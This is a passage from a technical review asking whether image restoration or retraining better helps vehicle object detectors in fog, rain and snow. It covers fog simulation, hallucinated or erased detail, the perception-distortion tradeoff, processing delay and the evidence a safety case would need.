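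The team attributes this to the filters making objects easier to find but harder to place accurately. Another possible explanation is that the filters disturbed the detector's confidence. Precision and recall are usually measured at one confidence threshold, while mAP covers all of them, and in snow the number of detections doubled as their confidence dropped. The test set also had only 104 images. Average precision for bicycles fell by 49.4 points, which alone lowers the mean over the six classes by 8 points, more than half of the total loss. The experiment is too small to support firm conclusions about individual classes, but it adds to the evidence that restoration rarely helps a detector already trained on real bad weather.

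### Why fog densities do not match between studies

When published values of β apply to relative depth, as they do in the work of Pouladi and colleagues and of Pei and colleagues, they cannot show whether restoration starts to help at a particular thickness of fog. The highest value in the Victoria study, 3.6, can be converted to a visibility only if we know how many metres a relative depth of 1 represents. The visibility is about 420 m (light fog) if it represents 500 m, but about 83 m (dense fog) if it represents 100 m.

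The relative depths in the Victoria study may also distort the fog. They come from MiDaS, a network whose outputs roughly follow the inverse of distance, and the fog program rescales these outputs and flips them so that larger means farther. If the nearest point is 10 m away and the farthest is the sky, a drone at 50 m has a relative depth of 0.8 and one at 200 m has 0.95. With β = 2.4, these drones keep 15% and 10% of their contrast. Real uniform fog that left 15% at 50 m would leave only 0.05% at 200 m. If the program works this way, it leaves distant drones far too visible, and those drones matter most for avoiding a collision.

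More realistic fog should reduce the gap between synthetic and real tests. Xie, Wei and colleagues presented SynFog in 2024, a dataset that simulates the physics of the whole process of forming a foggy image in a camera, instead of applying the haze formula to a finished photograph. Pouladi and colleagues report that it transferred better to real foggy scenes than simpler formulas or the output of an ordinary rendering engine. Another approach is to use computer-generated streets, because their distances are known exactly. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, generated 25,000 such scenes with fog. Training on them gave better segmentation of real fog around Zurich than earlier methods, and combining them with the older synthetic images improved it further.

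Unrealistic training images can harm both methods, since restorers and detectors mostly learn from the same synthetic weather. In the experiment by Jeon and colleagues described earlier, training on rendered rain cut one detector's score on real rain by almost a third. In fog, however, the flaws seem to harm restoration more. Fine-tuning on synthetic fog raised Dilation10's and RefineNet's segmentation scores on real fog by 2 to 3 points, whereas the DehazeFormer trained on synthetic fog lowered both detection and segmentation scores on ACDC. One plausible reason is that an unrealistic feature of the training images may not affect a detector when real images lack that feature, while a restorer applies what it learned to every pixel of every frame.

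### Where restoration has won

Restoration beat retraining in two of the experiments described earlier: Porav and colleagues' test on road markings seen through real water drops, and, at least on synthetic low-quality images, Guan and colleagues' test of the RASS restorer.

The information argument can account for both. Porav's team could collect pairs of wet and dry images automatically, far more than anyone could label by hand for segmentation. The restorer in RASS builds on Stable Diffusion, which was trained on an enormous collection of pictures. Both restorers therefore drew on information that the small set of labeled degraded images could not supply. Drops on a lens also suit restoration because they cover only part of the picture, and the intact surroundings give good evidence of what the damaged patch should look like.

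Restoration has less of this advantage in motorway fog, because fog affects the whole picture and large pretrained perception networks now have broad knowledge of their own. In the HazyDet experiments on drone images, retraining on just a few hundred labelled photographs of real fog worked better than dehazing. Zhao and colleagues found no improvement on real haze when they put a restorer in front of a detector trained on haze.

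### An experiment that would settle the question

Many restoration tests, including that of Shahzad and colleagues, compare raw and restored images only for a clean-trained detector. Many retraining tests leave restoration out. A decisive experiment would combine them on the same real scenes, with three versions of one detector:

| Detector's training | Tested on raw images | Tested on restored images |
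|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | yes | yes |
| Real bad-weather images, raw | yes | yes |
| Real bad-weather images, restored | – | yes |

The last row matters most because comparing a detector trained and tested on restored images with one trained and tested on raw images would show whether the restorer gives the detector any knowledge that the labels did not. The Victoria study left this row out, so its fog-trained detectors were tested on restored images without having trained on any. Sakaridis and colleagues and Pei and colleagues included it, but they used dehazers from before 2018, and their tests on real fog were small or covered only classification.

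Most of the data needed for this comparison already exists. ACDC has labeled bad-weather images, and its clear photographs of the same places would show how much the weather reduces accuracy. *WeatherBench* (2025) provides pairs of clean and degraded photographs taken in real rain, snow and haze, so the restorer could be trained without synthetic weather. Fog and rain would need separate scores, because restoration may work better than retraining for drops on the lens even if it does not for fog. Every version should also be tested on clear images, where a retrained detector may lose accuracy and a restorer may damage the image.

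Each version would need several training runs, because Gong and colleagues saw one method's score vary by 4.7 points between random starts, which is more than most of the gains discussed here. The researchers should also repeat the comparison with different amounts of labeled bad weather, for example 100, 400 and 1,600 images. In theory, the restorer's lead, if it has one, should shrink as the labels increase. The number of labels at which it disappears would measure how much labeling a restorer can replace. At the 3.3 hours that ACDC's annotators spent on each image, labeling 1,600 images for segmentation would take about 5,300 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. A carmaker could compare that one-time work with the computing time that a restorer needs for every frame in every vehicle.

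## Can restoration make a vehicle less safe?

The tests in the previous sections mostly compare average accuracy. A restorer can raise the average and still make a detector miss a pedestrian it would have found in the raw image. *Hidden Hazards* counts both the failures that restoration fixes and the ones it causes. In 20.2% of 600 scenes with synthetic fog, the driving model AutoVLA planned a path that would have hit a road user. Dehazing the images with the dark channel prior lowered the rate to 15.8%, about the same as on clear images. It prevented 36 planned collisions but caused 10 in scenes where the plan based on the foggy image had been safe.

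Chance may explain some of the 10 scenes, because two runs on identical clear images gave different outcomes in 5 of 688 scenes. The test also favoured dehazing, since the fog was simulated with the formula that the dark channel prior inverts. The net gain is real, but anyone approving such a system would want to know what went wrong in those 10 scenes.

### Invented and erased detail

A generative restorer, such as a diffusion model, can add things that were never in the scene. *HalluGen* (2025) calls such plausible but incorrect content a hallucination. Hallucinations arise whenever the degraded image leaves the original uncertain, even without an attacker.

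A sharp but wrong restoration is worse than a blurred one, because a confidence check can reject the blur. *Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing* (Adamenko, Ben Aharon and colleagues, 2026) compared five restoration networks on licence plates seen from steep angles. On real plates at extreme angles, restoration raised the share read correctly by software designed for plates by 15 to 38 percentage points. But the diffusion model SR3 sometimes returned a clean-looking plate with the wrong digits, while the non-generative networks left a blur.

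Restoration networks that don't generate new content can still remove real details. *Global Modeling Matters* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows rain-removal networks deleting white clothing straps because they look like rain streaks. The reflective strips on a road worker's vest are also thin and bright, so they might be removed too. Li and colleagues found that rain removal lowered detection scores and suspected a similar loss of detail, but they did not test that explanation.

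There seems to be no published count of how often restoration adds or erases road users in real bad-weather driving images, so the available evidence is indirect. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) reports that two dehazing networks that removed little haze or produced unstable textures lowered average precision by 3 to 8 points on HazyDet's drone images. In the Victoria fog study, restoration added about 25 false alarms on one short clip.

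Counting such errors is hard because the correct answer is often unknown. In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to add or remove bad weather in driving footage. They warn that ordinary training may leave the model inventing objects or altering the scene, so they reward it for keeping lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in place. A segmentation network marks these in the input and output videos, and the reward is the overlap between the two sets of marks, measured as intersection over union (IoU). They calculate it only when the model leaves the weather unchanged. When the weather differs, the segmentation network may miss a pedestrian in the bad-weather video, so a low score would not prove that the video model had invented one.

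### The trade-off between realism and accuracy

Suppose fog is so dense that a dark coat and the wall behind it have the same stored brightness, as at 200 m in the earlier example. The camera image is then the same whether or not a pedestrian is there. Suppose also that 10% of such images contain a pedestrian, whose coat would have a brightness of 40 without fog, and the rest contain only the wall, which would have a brightness of 120. The table compares three ways to restore the pixel where the pedestrian would be, over 1,000 such images.

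| Restorer's output | Mean squared error | Pedestrians erased, of 100 | Pedestrians invented, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average, 112 | 576 | all reduced to a faint smudge | none, but the same smudge |
| The more probable scene, 120 | 640 | 100 | 0 |
| A random draw, 40 in 10% of cases | 1,152 | 90 | 90 |

The average has the smallest error but looks unnatural, because no real scene has a brightness of 112 there. It preserves the uncertainty as a smudge 8 levels darker than the wall, which is 10% of the full difference. The second restorer always shows a convincing empty road. The third restorer's pictures are indistinguishable from real ones as a group, but it makes the most errors.

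Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this conflict is general. They measure realism by how well the best possible judge could tell restored images from real ones. If the degradation has destroyed information, a restorer can reduce its average error past a certain point only by becoming less realistic. This holds for any measure of error, although the conflict tends to be milder for measures that compare the content of images instead of their pixels. Perfect realism never requires more than twice the smallest possible mean squared error, a loss of 3 dB in PSNR. A random draw from the possible scenes has exactly twice the smallest error, as in the table.

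Their experiment with handwritten digits shows how rarer or more varied scenes can disappear. They added noise to pictures made up of 100 small images, of which about 9% on average were blank and the rest showed a digit. A program then chose the most probable original for each small image. As the noise increased, it chose blanks more and more often. Blanks are all identical, while every handwritten digit is slightly different, so no single digit image was as probable as a blank. An empty road has a similar advantage over a pedestrian, because pedestrians vary in position, pose and clothing.

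Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, extended the result from average error to uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy power, which describes how widely the restoration errors could be spread, given the degraded image. The smallest possible uncertainty U satisfies

U ≥ η · N

where N is the uncertainty that the degradation itself leaves about the original. The factor η is close to 1 if the output need not look real and rises to 2 for perfect realism. A restorer that produces perfectly realistic images therefore has at least twice the unavoidable uncertainty. In large images, even a small gain in realism can add a lot of uncertainty.

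Cohen and colleagues tested the theory on enlarging small images and filling in missing regions, but not on fog or driving. The bound applies to the image as a whole, so the extra uncertainty could fall on the leaves of a tree or on a cyclist. If the degradation has destroyed almost no information, N and twice N are both close to zero. The trade-off therefore matters little in light haze and most in dense fog or behind a large raindrop, where restoration would be most useful.

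### How a clean picture can hide the degradation

A vehicle should slow down when its cameras fail, but restoration can remove the signs of failure. In the earlier visibility check, paint and asphalt differed by 74 brightness levels at 10 m and 30 at 40 m, which implied a visibility of about 100 m. Accurate dehazing raises both differences to 100, so the same check on the restored image would give β = ln(100/100)/30 = 0, or perfectly clear air. Yet the restored image would have worse noise at long range than the original and would still be missing whatever the fog had completely hidden.

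The detector's confidence can mislead in the same way. In an example from *TaskGuard* (2026), a detector correctly identified a cow in a degraded image. After restoration, the image looked cleaner, but the detector called the cow a horse with higher confidence. This is one selected example, and restoration doesn't always raise confidence; filtering lowered it in the snow images of Saptoto and colleagues.

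*Hidden Hazards* provides the clearest evidence of how a vehicle responds. When dirt on the lens hid a road user, the driving model Qwen-Drive slowed down, covering about 1 m less over five seconds. The study's repair method then replaced all or part of the damaged image with a clear one taken two seconds earlier, and the model returned to its usual speed. Its collision rate rose from 3.3% to 4.2%, and from 3.2% to 4.3% in a similar test with glare, though both increases could be due to chance. In recordings made at night, the same repair halved the collision rate, from 13.9% to 7.0%, so returning to normal speed was not always harmful.

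However, a two-second-old image does less harm in these scenes than it would on many roads. The median speed in the main set was 1.9 m/s, and more than a third of the cars were standing still. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 m in two seconds, and a pedestrian who stepped into the road in that time would not appear in the older image.

Supporters of restoration can reply that a vehicle doesn't have to discard the raw image. One program can estimate visibility from it and limit the speed while the detector works on the restored version. This largely answers the objection if the speed limit still applies when the detector confidently reports an empty road. The two paths also need to stay separate, because a fault could send the restored image to the visibility check.

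Restoration may also make a detector's confidence threshold unreliable. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that thresholds tuned on ordinary images do not guarantee a particular miss rate when conditions change. It cites a test on Foggy Cityscapes in which recalibration made a detector's confidence more trustworthy, although its bounding boxes were still less accurate than in clear weather. Restored images also differ from ordinary ones, so engineers would have to set the threshold using restored images of real bad weather.

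### What the delay costs

Restoration also takes time, during which the vehicle keeps moving. Jiang, Gao and colleagues designed their restoration network, PW-FNet, to be fast. They report that it takes 55.7 ms per image, compared with 418.8 ms for the rival network NeRD-Rain. At 100 km/h, a car travels 1.5 m in 55.7 ms and 11.6 m in 418.8 ms.

These distances matter most when a car has only just enough room to stop. A car that would have stopped just short of an obstacle, braking at 5 m/s², hits it at about 14 km/h if restoration delays braking by 55.7 ms, and at about 39 km/h if the delay is 418.8 ms. Restoration is worth the delay only if it lets the detector find the obstacle from farther away, by more than the distance the car travels during the delay. Scores such as mAP don't measure that gain in distance.

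The 55.7 ms is for images of only 512 by 512 pixels, and it probably includes the detector, because the same table lists 22.7 ms for unrestored images. Elsewhere, the paper reports 39 ms for the small version of PW-FNet on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, four times as many. A front camera with 1,600 by 900 pixels produces a slightly larger image, so PW-FNet might take about 50 to 60 ms on it. The paper lists four Nvidia RTX 3090 desktop cards for training but gives no timing on a vehicle's computer.

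Other studies report longer delays on larger images. The table combines timings from Aryashad and colleagues and *Hidden Hazards*.

| Method | Image size | Graphics card | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAHE | 2,048 × 1,024 | RTX 2080 Ti | 55 ms | 1.5 m |
| MITNet | 2,048 × 1,024 | RTX 2080 Ti | 343 ms | 9.5 m |
| DehazeFormer | 2,048 × 1,024 | RTX 2080 Ti | 1,246 ms | 34.6 m |
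| MoCE-IR | 1,600 × 900 | A100 | 194 ms | 5.4 m |
| AdaIR | 1,600 × 900 | A100 | 214 ms | 5.9 m |

MoCE-IR and AdaIR each restore several kinds of degradation. Their timings are for one camera, so processing three cameras in turn would take about 0.6 seconds. Both processed images reduced to 800 by 450 pixels, which removes detail needed to detect distant objects. MITNet was the fastest of the dedicated defogging networks in the fog benchmark, but it lowered detection scores on real fog more than the others did.

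None of these timings comes from a computer built into a car or drone, and the A100 is a data-centre card.

In the PW-FNet paper, using the network to restore about 2,500 real rainy driving images raised the mAP of the detector YOLOv6 modestly, from 30.4 to 34.7. The other four rain-removal networks in the comparison also raised the score, a better result than Li and colleagues found with the networks of 2019. Most of PW-FNet's gain came from cars and buses, whose average precision rose by 6.5 and 4.9 points. Average precision for people rose by only 1.6 points, from 27.4 to 29.0.

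A vehicle can avoid part of the delay by running a detector on the raw image while restoration runs. It can then brake immediately for anything that detector finds, and add objects found in the restored image later. This requires more computing, and the vehicle still needs a rule for cases where the two detectors disagree.

### Restoring images that need no repair

A restorer that runs all the time mostly processes clear images. *Rain Removal in Traffic Surveillance* (2018) tested six rain-removal methods only on footage with rain or snow, and calls their behaviour on dry footage undefined. Even in bad weather, all six made a more advanced segmentation network perform worse, though five of them helped an older one.

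Restoration can cause new collisions even when it lowers the overall collision rate. In *Hidden Hazards*, applying the dark channel prior to 600 clear scenes lowered AutoVLA's collision rate from 16.3% to 15.5%. The filter prevented 24 collisions and caused 19, far more changes than repeated runs on the same images would produce. Such a filter changes which situations are dangerous on a clear day, so a manufacturer's tests without it no longer show how the vehicle will behave.

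Restoration can make a vehicle less safe overall. Because bad weather is rare, a small harm in clear weather can outweigh a large benefit in fog. Suppose 1% of driving minutes are foggy, and a restorer prevents 20 missed pedestrians per 1,000 foggy minutes but causes one miss per 1,000 clear minutes. Over 100,000 minutes, it prevents 20 misses and causes 99.

The obvious solution is to use restoration only when needed. *JarvisIR* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to choose among several specialised restorers for driving images. The model is trained partly on human feedback to reduce hallucinations. *TaskGuard* instead estimates whether each restoration helped by comparing the restorer's changes with the parts of the image to which the detector is most sensitive.

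Switching reduces unnecessary processing, but a wrong choice can be worse than no restoration. In *Hidden Hazards*, the program that finds damaged areas compares each image with an earlier clear one. It marked about two thirds of the picture as damaged in fog and nothing in rain. On foggy scenes not used to design the method, repainting the marked areas with ProPainter, a network that fills in missing parts of a video, raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate from 5.2% to 10.0%. An older filling-in method raised it to 9.3%. The dark channel prior gave 4.5% on the same images, not clearly different from no repair. Both filling-in methods had worked well when dirt hid a road user, so the harm came from using them on the wrong kind of degradation.

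### What a safety case would need

A manufacturer that wants to use restoration has to show that it makes no dangerous situation unacceptably worse. PSNR can't be used to show this, because a restorer with a lower PSNR can still lead to better detection. In *SenseWeather* (2026), all five detectors did better with a restorer that received depth and infrared images as well as colour than with the colour-only version, even though its PSNR was lower on a separate set of paired images (13.4 against 14.3 dB).

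An mAP score is more relevant to safety, but it averages over objects regardless of their importance. A parked car on the far side of the road counts as much as one in the vehicle's path. The score also covers all confidence levels, while a vehicle uses one threshold. Safety evidence should therefore include the miss rate at that threshold for specific hazards, such as a dark-clothed pedestrian in fog at the distance where braking must begin. Tests should measure these rates on the whole system, including the delay from running the restorer on the vehicle's own computer.

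Engineers should also test each scene with and without restoration, and report the failures it prevents separately from those it causes. Under ISO 21448, an image that makes a restoration algorithm erase a person would count as a triggering condition, so engineers would have to look for the common cause of the failures that restoration introduces, in both real and synthetic fog.

Measuring rare failures requires large tests. The 10 new collisions among 600 foggy scenes suggest a rate of about 1.7%, but with so few events the true rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 3%. Even with no new collisions, the test could only have shown with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 0.5%. To show a rate below 0.01%, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 independent scenes of the same hazard with no new failures. By comparison, ACDC has only about 1,000 labeled images of fog.
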